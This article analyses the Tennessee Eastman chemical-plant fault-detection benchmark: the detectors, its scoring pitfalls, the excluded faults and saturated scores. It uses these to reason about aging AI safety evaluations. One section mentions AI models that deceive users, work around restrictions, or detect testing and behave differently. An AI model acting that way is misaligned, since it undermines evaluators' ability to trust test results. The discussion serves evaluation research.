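# What the Tennessee Eastman fault benchmark shows about aging AI safety evaluations

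## What is the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, and what is it supposed to measure?

The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer simulation of a chemical plant. James Downs and Ernest Vogel, who worked on process control at the Tennessee Eastman Company, presented it at a meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers in 1990 and published it in 1993. For about three decades engineers have used it as the standard test of fault detectors, programs that read a plant's instruments and raise an alarm when something has gone wrong. A researcher with a new detector runs it on data from the simulated plant, works out how much of each fault it catches, and compares the result with other people's. This makes the process a benchmark, a shared task with fixed data and scoring for comparing methods.

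Benchmarks become less useful as they age, and the Tennessee Eastman benchmark is old enough to show how. This matters outside chemical engineering because companies that build large AI models rely on similar tests, with fixed tasks and scores, to judge whether a model is dangerous. Most of those tests are only a few years old.

### The plant

The simulator follows a real industrial process whose chemistry and operating conditions the company altered for proprietary reasons, according to Chiang and Braatz (2002), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*. The chemicals therefore have letters for names. Four gases (A, C, D and E) react to form two liquid products, G and H:

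A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Two side reactions produce an unwanted byproduct, F. The feeds also contain an inert gas, B. All the reactions give off heat.

The process uses five pieces of equipment. The gases react in the reactor, and a condenser cools the output. A separator splits the liquid from the remaining vapor, a compressor returns most of that vapor to the reactor, and a stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid before G and H leave the plant. Operators must continuously vent a little of the recycled vapor because B would otherwise build up.

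The plant has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, which a controller can adjust (mostly valves, plus the speed of the reactor's stirrer). Of the measurements, 22 are continuous readings such as temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. The other 19 are chemical compositions from analyzers, which sample the reactor feed and the vented gas every 6 minutes and the product every 15 minutes. Each result arrives one full interval after its sample is taken.

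Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, called the Tennessee Eastman process "much more complex than it appears on first examination". They offered it as a problem in process control, which means keeping a plant at its intended operating point, and supplied the FORTRAN code on request. Shell had published a test problem in 1986, and Amoco and Johnson Wax followed with theirs. According to Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues (2001), in *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant*, Eastman wanted to give academics a problem with many of the difficulties that people in industry meet. Downs later described it, in Downs and Skogestad (2011), *An industrial and academic perspective on plantwide control*, as a way to compare approaches to plant-wide control.

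Fault detection was near the end of the original list of uses for the Tennessee Eastman plant. *Base Control for the Tennessee Eastman Problem* (McAvoy and Ye, 1994) repeats the list: plant-wide control design, multivariable control, optimization, predictive control, adaptive control, nonlinear control, process diagnostics, and education. The test that made the plant famous among fault-detection researchers is therefore a secondary use of something Downs and Vogel designed for another purpose.

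### Why the plant must run under feedback control

The simulated plant needs controllers before it can be used to record data. Without them, it quickly drifts out of its permitted operating range and shuts down, as *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* explains. The University of Maryland's *Exercise 10 Tuning The Reactor Cooling Water Temperature Loop* traces the instability to the reactor. The reactions release heat, which speeds them up, so they release even more heat. A controller that adjusts the reactor's cooling removes this instability. Liquid levels need controllers too, because an uncontrolled level keeps rising or falling until a vessel overflows or runs dry.

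A feedback controller compares a measurement with its target, the setpoint, and moves a valve to close the gap. This is good for the plant but makes faults harder to detect. In Fault 4, for example, the water that cools the reactor suddenly arrives warmer than usual. Larsson and colleagues point out that a controller easily counteracts this by raising the flow of cooling water. The reactor temperature returns to its setpoint and stays there. The fault is still present, but its lasting trace is in the flow of cooling water, so someone watching only the temperature would think the plant was running normally.

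Fault 4 is not unusual. McAvoy and Ye found that closing the plant's fast inner control loops sharply reduced the impact of seven of the 15 disturbances that have a published description. Chiang and Braatz warn that loops that pull variables back to their setpoints can disguise a fault that is still acting on the plant. A fault is detectable if it leaves a trace that the available measurements could pick up in the available time, so detectability depends partly on the controller.

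### How the control problem became fault-detection data

Evan Russell, Leo Chiang and Richard Braatz, at the University of Illinois, produced the data files that turned the simulator into a standard detection test. Other researchers had already used the simulator for monitoring studies in the 1990s. The Illinois group would have preferred real plant data with known faults, but no such data was public for any large chemical plant (Russell, Chiang and Braatz, 2000, *Tennessee Eastman Process*). So they added a complete control scheme, published by Lyman and Georgakis in 1995, to the original code, simulated the plant with one fault at a time, and released the results and the code.

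According to notes from the group's Large Scale Systems Research Laboratory, each row in the files is one sample, and the simulator records a sample every 3 minutes. The 52 columns are the 41 measurements and 11 of the 12 manipulated variables, with the stirrer speed left out. There is one training file and one test file for each of 21 faults and for normal operation, which the group calls Fault 0. Downs and Vogel built the first 20 faults into the simulator as disturbances, and the last is an addition.

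| Faults | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Sudden step | Feed composition, feed or cooling-water temperature, loss of a feed, loss of feed pressure |
| 8–12 | Random variation | Feed composition, feed temperature, cooling-water temperature |
| 13 | Slow drift | Reaction kinetics |
| 14–15 | Sticking valve | Cooling water for the reactor (14) and the condenser (15) |
| 16–20 | Unknown | Downs and Vogel kept the causes secret on purpose |
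| 21 | Stuck valve | The valve on the combined A and C feed stays in one position |

A test run lasts 48 simulated hours. The plant runs normally for the first 8, then the fault starts and continues to the end. At 20 samples an hour, that makes 960 rows, the first 160 normal and the other 800 faulty.

The data come in separate files for building a detector and for scoring it, a division called the split. The group's own descriptions of the training half don't quite agree. Chiang and Braatz say a training run lasts 25 hours, which would make 500 rows, while the laboratory's notes list 480 for every training file. Chiang and Braatz also write that they generated no training runs for the faults, although the laboratory's collection has one for each. The second mismatch is more important because a detector that learns only from normal data has to recognize faults it has no examples of, while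 a program trained on examples of Fault 4 has a much easier job when Fault 4 turns up in the test.

The files also contain just one test run per fault. Chiang and Braatz changed the random seed from run to run, but a published score for Fault 10 is still based on a single simulated episode of that fault. Later data sets are far larger. For example, *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, which Reinartz and colleagues presented in 2021, has 500 runs of every fault in each of six operating modes.

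### The simplest detector, step by step

The simplest commonly used detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes many correlated variables with a few combinations of them. It needs only data from normal operation.

Start with the normal training file, which has n rows and 52 columns. From each column subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that a temperature in degrees and a flow in kilograms per hour count equally. Stack the scaled rows into a matrix Z and compute its covariance matrix:

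S = ZᵀZ / (n − 1)

The analyst next finds the eigenvectors of S, written p₁ to p₅₂, and their eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₅₂, ordered from largest to smallest. Each eigenvector is a direction in which the plant's variables tend to move together, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the normal data along that direction. The analyst keeps only the first *a* directions, often choosing *a* so that they cover a set share of the total variance. Two competent analysts can easily choose different values of *a*.

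Now take a new sample. Scale it with the means and standard deviations from the training data, call the result z, and project it onto each kept direction to get its scores, tᵢ = pᵢ · z. The first statistic, T-squared, adds up the squared scores, each divided by its normal variance:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

On normal data each term averages about 1, so T² averages about a. It grows when the plant moves unusually far along a direction in which it normally varies.

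The second statistic, Q, covers whatever the kept directions miss. Rebuild the sample from its scores, ẑ = t₁p₁ + … + tₐpₐ, and add up the squared differences between the real sample and the rebuilt one:

Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (z₅₂ − ẑ₅₂)²

Q grows when variables stop moving together in the usual way. Fault 6 is a good example. The supply of A fails, so the flow of A drops to zero, and the controller responds by opening the A valve all the way. In normal running a wider valve means more flow. A wide-open valve with no flow breaks that relation, and a break of this kind raises Q. (A fault as violent as this one should push T² up as well.)

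The detector then needs a control limit for each statistic, a value that normal data rarely exceeds. Let α be the share of normal samples that the analyst is willing to see above the limit, say 1 percent. If the data follow a normal distribution, the limit for T² is

T² limit = [a(n² − 1) / (n(n − a))] × F(a, n − a)

where F(a, n − a) is the value that an F-distributed variable with a and n − a degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. With 480 training rows and 10 kept directions, the limit at 1 percent comes to about 24, against an average of about 10. Chiang and Braatz use the same formula with a = 2 to watch pairs of variables.

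The usual limit for Q is an approximation from the dropped eigenvalues. Let θ₁ be their sum, θ₂ the sum of their squares and θ₃ the sum of their cubes, and let h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²). Then

Q limit = θ₁ × [1 + c·h·√(2θ₂)/θ₁ + θ₂·h(h − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h)

where c is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (2.33 for 1 percent).

The detector raises an alarm when T² or Q goes above its limit, so it raises more false alarms than it would with either statistic alone. If each one exceeds its limit on 1 percent of normal samples, independently of the other, the detector raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent of them.

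Both formulas assume that samples are independent, but samples from this plant are taken 3 minutes apart and resemble their neighbors. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* cautions that such correlation over time makes the theoretical limits invalid. A common alternative is to set the limit at the value that, for instance, 99 percent of some data from normal operation stays below. The choice of that data then becomes part of the method, and the actual alarm rate may still differ from the one the analyst asked for, so someone has to measure it.

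### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how a detector does on a test run. The detection rate is the share of samples taken during the fault that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that it flags. (Chiang and Braatz, like many others, report the missed-detection rate, which is 1 minus the detection rate.)

Suppose a detector flags 8 of the 160 normal samples in a test run and 600 of the 800 faulty ones. Its false-alarm rate is 8/160 = 5 percent and its detection rate is 600/800 = 75 percent. The odds that a random sample from the run is faulty are 800 to 160, or 5 to 1. Among the flagged samples, the odds are 600 to 8, or 75 to 1, so an alarm from this detector is real evidence of a fault.

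On another fault, the same detector flags 8 of the 160 normal samples and 40 of the 800 faulty ones. Now both rates are 5 percent. It is tempting to say that the detector caught a little of the fault, but it caught none of it. Among the samples with alarms the odds are 40 to 8, which is 5 to 1 again, exactly what they were before anyone looked. A program that ignored the plant and flagged one sample in 20 at random would do just as well. In general,

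odds of a fault after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

and when the two rates are equal the alarm changes nothing. This holds at any level. A program that flags every sample has a detection rate of 100 percent, a false-alarm rate of 100 percent, and no skill whatsoever.

A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false-alarm rate, and small gaps between the two may be due to chance. With 160 independent normal samples and a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the measured rate would typically vary by about 1.7 percentage points by chance. The samples aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A detection rate of 7 percent against a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is therefore weak evidence that a method detects the fault.

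Chiang and Braatz's combined detector had a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent on the fault-free test run. It flagged every faulty sample for Faults 4 to 7 and 92 percent of those for Fault 10. Like most detectors, it did badly on Faults 3, 9 and 15.

For Fault 18, they report that all 52 variables behave normally for the first 5 hours after the fault begins. Then the separator temperature and the temperature of its cooling water become abnormal, and an hour later 27 variables are abnormal. Those first 5 hours contain 100 of the run's 800 faulty samples. The detector missed 76 samples, or 9.5 percent, and that period probably accounts for most of them. The detection rate would be the same if the detector had noticed the fault at once and then missed 76 samples scattered through the run, though the difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

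### The AI evaluations on the other side of the comparison

AI developers and outside testers run two kinds of safety evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives its users or works around a restriction to finish a task.

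If testers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer can use that finding, called a rule-out, to justify releasing the model without extra safeguards. If they find the capability, the developer may add protections, limit access, or hold the model back. Alignment results can affect whether the developer releases a model at all, how closely it monitors the model, and how much the model may do without a person checking.

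In AI safety evaluation, as in fault detection, a test that finds nothing can mean that nothing is there or that the test could not have detected it. But there are reasons to expect AI evaluations to age differently from the Tennessee Eastman data. The Illinois group switched each fault on at hour 8 and knew the right answer for every row. Testers of an AI model usually have no such answer key, because they are trying to find out whether the model has a given capability. The simulated plant also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing a detector on it, while an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and act differently.

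## Why do most detectors miss faults 3, 9 and 15?

Faults 3 and 9 affect the temperature at which D, one of the four reacting gases, enters the plant. In Fault 3 the temperature jumps to a new level and stays there, and in Fault 9 it fluctuates at random. Fault 15 is a sticking valve on the water that cools the condenser. The plant's controllers compensate for all three so well that only tiny traces remain, such as a slight shift or slightly larger swings in the flow of cooling water. A detector that checks each sample on its own can hardly tell these traces from noise.

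### How feedback control absorbs the three faults

No instrument measures the temperature of the D feed (Duma, Jorry and colleagues, 2025, *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*), so a detector has to pick up Faults 3 and 9 from their effects downstream. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever (2010), in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, worked out what those effects should be.

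In Fault 3, one of the reactor's feeds changes temperature, and the reactor begins to warm or cool slightly. The controller adjusts the flow of cooling water until the reactor returns to its setpoint. After that, the average reactor temperature is the same as before, and the only lasting sign of the fault is a slightly different average flow of cooling water.

Faults 9 and 15 don't even shift an average. In Fault 9, the feed temperature varies around an unchanged mean, so the temperature of the water leaving the reactor's cooling system varies a bit more than usual. In Fault 15, the condenser's cooling water valve sticks until the controller has pushed hard enough to free it, then jumps. This makes the flow of cooling water cycle up and down, which raises its variance.

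A fault can be easy to detect even when the controllers compensate for it. In Fault 4 the controllers also bring the reactor back to its setpoint, but they need a large and permanent change in cooling water to do it. *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Paiva and colleagues, 2019) compares five detectors, all of which flagged at least 98.9 percent of the faulty samples in Fault 4. The paper calls Faults 4, 5 and 7 "back-to-control" faults because the measurements return to normal while some valves stay outside their normal range. It calls Faults 3, 9 and 15 "controllable", meaning that the disturbance barely affects the state of the plant.

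Noise accounts for the remaining difficulty. According to *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Agarwal, Mireles Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), someone with a perfect model of the plant and noise-free data could diagnose all three faults correctly. At the simulator's noise levels, most attempts to diagnose them fail.

### Why one sample at a time is not enough

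Suppose Fault 3 shifts the flow of cooling water by a tenth of its normal standard deviation. A detector that watches only this flow, with limits that normal data exceed 5 percent of the time, would flag 5.1 percent of samples during the fault. Over the 800 faulty samples of a test run, that is about 41 alarms, compared with 40 expected by chance.

T² does no better, because a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation along one of the directions it keeps raises its average by about 0.01. The alarm limit in the earlier example was about 24.

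Yet the data do contain information about these faults. Chance moves the average of 800 independent samples by about 1/√800, or 0.035 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is nearly three times as large. Samples from this plant are not independent, so evidence builds up more slowly, but a method that combines many samples can still detect a shift that no single sample would reveal.

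### What Bin Shams, Budman and Duever found

Bin Shams and colleagues used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts, which do exactly this kind of accumulation. For a variable with normal mean μ, the chart keeps two running totals that start at zero:

C⁺ᵢ = max[0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − (μ + k)]

C⁻ᵢ = max[0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ + (μ − k) − xᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the newest sample and k is an allowance, typically half the shift the analyst wants to detect. While the plant runs normally, each sample lowers each total by k on average, so both keep falling back to zero. If the mean rises by 2k, each sample adds k on average to the first total, which climbs until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. The second total climbs in the same way when the mean falls.

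A CUSUM chart can also monitor variance by plotting the square root of each sample's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. For normally distributed data, these values have a distribution close to normal, with a mean of 0.822 and a standard deviation of 0.349. If the original variable starts to swing more widely, this mean goes up, and the ordinary CUSUM chart can detect the rise.

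The group simulated the plant under Lyman and Georgakis's control scheme, switched the faults on after the usual 8 hours, and let the simulations run for hundreds of hours. They used their knowledge of the process to choose one variable for each fault, and averaged the time from the start of the fault to the alarm over simulations with different random noise. They also fed the three cumulative sums into a single T² chart, so that operators would have just one to watch.

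| Fault | Variable | Average time to alarm, that variable's chart | Average time to alarm, combined chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Flow of reactor cooling water | 127.05 hours | 102.40 hours |
| 9 | Temperature of cooling water leaving the reactor | 8.20 hours | 276.05 hours |
| 15 | Flow of condenser cooling water | 41.00 hours | 89.65 hours |

The standard test run has 40 faulty hours, less than a third of the 127 hours that the Fault 3 chart takes on average to raise an alarm. The average for Fault 15 is just past the end of the run, so the chart would raise an alarm in time on some runs but not others. For Fault 9, an alarm after 8.2 hours leaves almost 32 faulty hours. If the chart then stayed above its limit, it would score about 80 percent on a fault that most papers treat as undetectable.

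Some newer data sets have longer runs. ICE's *Fault diagnosis*, a documentation page for a software library, describes runs of 100 hours in which the fault starts after 30. The remaining 70 hours would be longer than the average wait for Fault 15 but not for Fault 3.

Detection depended heavily on choosing the right variable. The group also tried a multivariate CUSUM on all the available measurements, and it failed to detect any of the three faults. The combined chart had a milder version of the same problem. Adding two variables that have little to do with Fault 9 probably lengthened the time to detect it from 8 hours to 276. In a real plant nobody knows in advance which fault will occur, so the single-variable times are optimistic.

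Detection also depends on how the controller is tuned. For Fault 15, Bin Shams and colleagues retuned the main controller in the condenser's cooling loop and found that the combined chart raised its alarm much sooner. The retuning also made the condenser's cooling-water valve swing more widely, which could wear it out faster. They did not try retuning for Faults 3 and 9.

Lowering the alarm threshold shortens detection time but causes more false alarms, and the published table doesn't include the matching rate of false alarms on a healthy plant. So 127 hours is better read as a rough figure than as a precise property of Fault 3.

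Whether a fault is undetectable thus depends on the method, the length of the test and the tuning of the controllers. With some methods, even an easy fault can be undetectable. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, trained a neural network on normal data only and measured its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The network got 0.500 on Fault 3, 0.537 on Fault 9 and 0.519 on Fault 15.

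It also scored 0.515 on Fault 4, which even simple detectors catch almost completely. This is probably because the method subtracts each stretch of data's own mean from every variable before the network processes it. The lasting effect of Fault 4 is a shift in the average flow of cooling water, which the subtraction removes. The subtraction would also remove the trace of Fault 3, so a score of 0.500 from this network is weak evidence about how detectable Fault 3 is.

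### Dropping the faults from the average

In 2001, Chiang, Russell and Braatz compared several multivariate methods and excluded faults 3, 9 and 15 from the overall ranking because every method missed them so often, according to Bin Shams and colleagues. Later papers on other methods did the same. By 2021, *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* called this "the common rule to exclude the three faults". Ammar Khodja and colleagues, who kept all 20 of the original faults, say that most work still excludes these three.

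The reason papers give for leaving out these faults has become a stronger claim over time. Heo and Lee (2018), in *Fault detection and classification using artificial neural networks*, left the three faults out because earlier work had found no observable change in the mean or the variance, and the 2021 paper repeats this reason. By then, Bin Shams and his coauthors had already built working charts that detect Fault 3 from a shifted mean and Faults 9 and 15 from raised variances. The changes are present but too small for most methods to observe in 40 hours.

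The effect on the headline number is large. Suppose a detector scores 95 percent on 18 faults and 5 percent on the other three. Its mean over all 21 is

(18 × 95 + 3 × 5) / 21 = 82.1 percent

and its mean without the three is 95 percent. Nothing about the detector has changed. The 13-point difference is much bigger than the margins by which new methods usually claim to beat old ones. Heo and Lee's neural network, for example, averaged 97.73 percent over 17 faults, and the best of the older methods in their comparison averaged 96.32 percent.

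Published results show the same jump. Sun and colleagues report a detection rate for every fault, so a reader can compute both averages. Their recurrent neural network averages 91.5 percent over 18 faults and 79.2 percent over all 21. Either average is a fair summary if the reader knows which faults it covers, but comparing a 17-fault mean from one paper with a 20-fault mean from another is misleading.

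### Papers that report catching them

Some later papers report detecting the faults that others drop. Samuel and Cao (2016), in *Dynamic Latent Variable Modelling and Fault Detection of Tennessee Eastman Challenge Process*, and Du and Du (2018), in *Fault Detection using Empirical Mode Decomposition based PCA and CUSUM*, report detecting all three, as do Agarwal and colleagues. Duma and colleagues report detecting Faults 3 and 9 and did not select Fault 15 for their paper.

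| Paper | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 | Faulty data used to build the detector? | Change to the usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel and Cao | 65.9% | 90.1% | 99.6% | No | An alarm needs three samples in a row |
| Du and Du | 3.9 hours to alarm | 32.7 hours | 30.3 hours | Yes | New fault sizes, low noise, 6-minute samples |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 81.6% | 99.4% | 100% | Yes | Test signals added to the plant |
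| Duma and colleagues | Chart only | Chart only | Not shown | Yes | None |

Two of the four changed the plant or the faults. Agarwal's group made a setpoint jump between two levels on a designed pseudo-random schedule, for 40 samples (2 hours) at a time, every 4 hours. For Fault 15 they varied the separator temperature setpoint, which forces the condenser's sticking valve to move and makes the sticking visible in the data. This is sensible because it addresses the cause of the difficulty, which is that the controllers normally keep everything too still for the fault to show. The result probably holds for a plant whose operators are willing to disturb it on purpose. It isn't evidence about detection from the standard data, and the rival methods in the comparison had no such signal.

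Du and Du defined their own faults. Their Fault 3 moves the mean of an input from 5 to 10 percent, with random disturbances on top, and they say they assumed small measurement noise. The original faults are hard to detect mostly because of noise, so Du and Du's 3.9 hours and Bin Shams's 127 hours are results for different problems.

Their comparison has another flaw. They list the earlier detection times as 114.8, 142.2 and 65.3 hours. To within a tenth of an hour, these are the averages of the two columns in the 2010 table above, so they mix the single-variable charts with the combined chart. For Fault 9, the better of the two older charts took 8.2 hours, but the average is 142.2 hours. The new method's 32.7 hours therefore looks like an improvement, although it is about four times as long as the better chart took.

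Training on examples of the faults is legitimate, but it no longer tests whether a detector can find a fault it hasn't seen. Duma and colleagues gave each of the 52 variables its own adjustable setting and tuned these settings to separate a normal run from a faulty one. When they tuned on Fault 3 and tested on a separate run of Fault 3, the control chart detected the fault. This supports only the claim that a detector can learn to recognize Fault 3 from an example of it. Duma and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs faulty data.

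They made a harder test by tuning on Faults 1 and 3 and then testing on Fault 9, which was new to the detector. They describe the result as unimpressive compared with those for the easy faults, though better than those of two other tuning methods. They present it in charts without detection rates, so a reader can't work out how many Fault 9 samples the detector caught.

Agarwal's group also trained on labelled examples of every fault, and there may have been leakage (test information reaching the detector during training). They describe a 72-hour simulation for each fault, with the first 24 hours for training and the remaining 48 for testing. If that was one continuous simulation, the network was tested on a later part of the same episode it had learned from. Testing on an independent run of each fault would resolve this concern.

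Only Samuel and Cao report high detection rates from normal training data and an unchanged plant, which makes their claim the most surprising. They used canonical variate analysis, which looks for combinations of past measurements that best predict future ones. Running PCA first improved it slightly. Their detector caught Fault 3 after 15 minutes. Dynamic PCA, a version of PCA that includes earlier samples, scored zero on all three faults under the same rules.

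They report no false alarms for any method, but their rule requires three consecutive samples above the limit, which makes false alarms rare for almost any detector over a short stretch of normal operation. Their chart for Fault 9 does support them, because the statistic crosses its limit at about sample 172, 12 samples after the fault begins. A long, new run of normal operation would be a much stronger check, but they don't describe one.

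Such a run matters because the method can easily overfit. It uses 15 past samples of up to 52 variables, or as many as 780 numbers at a time, and detectors like this typically have only 480 or 960 rows of normal data for training. A model of that size can fit its training run so closely that it classifies other normal data as abnormal.

After tuning, Sun's recurrent network was a linear model of how the plant's state changes over time, which is close to what canonical variate analysis builds. At a false-alarm rate of 4.75 percent, it flagged 5.00 percent of samples in each of Faults 3 and 9, and 7.12 percent in Fault 15. Samuel and Cao's detection rate for Fault 3 was about 60 points higher, although their model was related and also trained on normal data. They may have found something that Sun's group missed, but their result should count as unconfirmed until someone repeats it with a proper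 false-alarm measurement.

Some claims are hard to assess. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports better detection on difficult faults including 9 and 15, with an overall F1 score of 0.896. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. On a standard test run, where 800 of the 960 samples are faulty, a program that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 0.909. If the 0.896 comes from runs like that, it isn't evidence that the method can detect difficult faults.

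The same applies to older scores that papers copy into their tables without false-alarm rates. Agarwal and colleagues list an earlier neural network that scores 79.4 percent on Fault 3 but only 56.6 percent on Fault 4. A detector that could pick up the slight trace of Fault 3 should not miss nearly half of Fault 4, which simple methods catch.

### Whether to keep the three faults in the benchmark

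The best argument for removing Faults 3, 9 and 15 comes from the people who run plants. Sun and colleagues argue that a detector should not raise an alarm for a fault the controllers are handling, because operators have nothing to do about it and will learn to distrust a system that keeps alerting them. On this view, the detection rate for these faults should equal the false-alarm rate, and a benchmark that gives credit for higher rates rewards the wrong behavior.

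In the results from Sun's group, one comparison method, a dynamic PCA that keeps all its components, flagged 22 percent of samples in Fault 3, 21 percent in Fault 9 and 37 percent in Fault 15. Over the other 18 faults it averages 95.5 percent to the recurrent network's 91.5, a lead of 4 points. Over all 21 the lead grows to 6.5 points, and the increase comes entirely from alarms that the group considers a defect.

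It isn't clear whether those alarms are a defect. The method's false-alarm rate on the normal validation data was 5 percent, and if that rate held on the test runs, flagging 22 percent of Fault 3 would be real evidence of detection. But the group noticed that the method attributed Fault 3 to several variables before the fault had started, which suggests that its false-alarm rate was higher on the test runs. Every test run starts with 160 normal samples, so anyone who reports a high score on these faults can also report the false-alarm rate from the same run.

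Bin Shams and colleagues disagree that the faults are unimportant, saying they may have economic or operational effects. This argument is most convincing for Fault 15, a sticking valve. The valve may need repair, and the better the controllers compensate for it, the less likely anyone is to notice the problem without a detector.

The argument for keeping the faults doesn't depend on whether operators care about them. A test with classes that ordinary methods can't pass has a built-in check on inflated results. If a detector has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and no ability to detect the three faults, then even perfect scores on the other 18 give it a mean of

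(18 × 100 + 3 × 5) / 21 = 86.4 percent

Anyone who reports a higher mean over all 21 faults at that false-alarm rate is implicitly claiming to detect at least one of the three, and the reader can ask how. Fault 3 is the best check of such a claim, because the 2010 charts needed more than 100 hours to detect it. Fault 9 is a poorer check, since a suitable chart caught it in about 8 hours.

A high score on these faults is a reason to examine a method more closely, but it doesn't prove the method is wrong. The check would also fail if researchers tuned their methods to score about 5 percent on Fault 3 to look honest.

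Papers can give both sides most of what they want by reporting the three faults separately, with the false-alarm rate from the same runs, and leaving them out of the main average. Researchers should decide this before they see their results, because dropping a class after a method has failed on it raises the average without improving the method. Removing the classes from the data would be a worse choice. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever found the traces of these faults by going back to the three classes that earlier comparisons had set aside.

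## When do scores stop telling one method from another?

With Faults 3, 9 and 15 left out of the average, the best Tennessee Eastman scores have almost no room to improve. In *A Compact CNN-Transformer Model for Robust Fault Diagnosis in Large-Scale Chemical Processes*, Pal, Ray and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to identify whether the plant was operating normally or had one of the 18 remaining faults. Their new design was right 99.92 percent of the time, and the older baseline design 99.86 percent. The original test files for these 19 classes hold 18,240 rows, and on a test of that size the gap would be about 11 rows.

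Pal and colleagues call such baselines "near-saturated" and concede that the numerical gain is slight. They argue instead that their method makes fewer mistakes within individual faults, but at 8 errors per 10,000 samples against 14, very few mistakes are left to compare.

Scores like these have saturated, meaning they are so close to the maximum that a better method has no room to score noticeably higher. A benchmark can also lose its discrimination (its power to tell better methods from worse ones) when scores are well below the maximum. Random variation may be larger than the differences between methods, or the scoring rule may give high scores to a program with no skill.

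### How much a gap of one point means

In the original data, a detection rate comes from 800 faulty samples, so one percentage point is 8 samples, or 24 minutes of plant time. Suppose a detector would catch 90 percent of the samples of some fault in the long run. If the 800 samples were independent, its measured rate would typically miss that figure by about 1.1 points:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 800) = 0.011

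But successive samples aren't independent. If the correlation between one sample's alarm and the next is r, and it fades steadily with distance, then n samples are equivalent to roughly n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. The value of r varies with the fault and the method, but if it were 0.9, for example, the 800 samples would be equivalent to about 42, and the typical error would grow to 4.6 points. Even a mean over 18 faults would then move by about 1.1 points through chance alone, compared with the 1.4 points by which Heo and Lee's network beat the best older method in their comparison.

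Two methods scored on the same test run are affected by the same random variation, so comparing them is more precise than comparing methods scored on separate runs. Their scores differ only because of the samples on which they disagree. Suppose method A catches 14 samples that B misses, and B catches 6 that A misses. A then leads by 8 samples, or one percentage point. If the 20 disagreements were independent coin flips, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time. Disagreements usually aren't independent, because they come in clusters. A method can gain the whole percentage point by detecting one fault 24 minutes sooner in a single run.

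The original files contain only one test run per fault, so they can't show how often that would happen again. This part of the problem is easy to fix, since anyone can run the simulator again with new random noise.

### Twenty-seven methods on the same data

More data doesn't help if the score can't separate the methods. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, ran the largest comparison on the simulated plant up to that time. They trained 27 neural-network detectors on normal data only. They used a version of the data with 500 runs for each of 20 faults and gave every method the same 24 hours of computing for tuning and testing.

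Each method has two scores. F1 depends on an alarm threshold, and the reported value is the best F1 each method reached. The other score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. At each threshold, the curve shows the share of faulty samples the detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

Hartung's group left one of the 27 entries untrained, with random weights, as a check on the others. It was an autoencoder, a network that usually learns to compress and rebuild normal data, so that a badly rebuilt sample signals a fault.

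| F1 score | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| 0.9353 to 0.9699 | 7 |
| 0.9334 to 0.9337 | 4 |
| 0.9333 | 8, including the untrained network |
| 0.9074 to 0.9327 | 8 |

The untrained network came 11th overall, ahead of 16 trained ones. Eight methods have the same F1 score to four decimal places, and four more are within 0.0004 of it.

Hartung and colleagues still ranked the eight tied methods separately, 12th to 19th on F1, by using the unrounded scores. The overall ranking averages a method's places on F1 and AUPRC, so differences in the fifth decimal place affect the final order. GenAD, the lowest of the eight, came joint 19th overall. If it had been the highest of them, it would have come joint 14th.

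### What flagging every sample scores

Eight networks with quite different designs should not have scores that match to four decimal places if each makes its own mistakes, but their scores would match if they all flagged everything.

Let p be the share of the scored samples that are faulty. A program that flags every sample has a detection rate of 1, and a share p of its alarms are correct. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is therefore

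F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

Solving for p gives p = F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.9333 corresponds to p = 0.875, or seven faulty samples for every normal one. Allowing for rounding, p has to be between 87.48 and 87.51 percent. So if seven eighths of the scored samples were faulty, the eight tied methods reached their best F1 by flagging everything or very nearly everything.

This is an inference from arithmetic, because Hartung and colleagues don't give p, the share of faulty samples in their test. Neither does the documentation of TimeSeAD, a software library that loads the same data and comes from some of the same people. How good the whole table looks depends on p.

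| Samples scored | Faulty share | F1 of flagging everything | Methods that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
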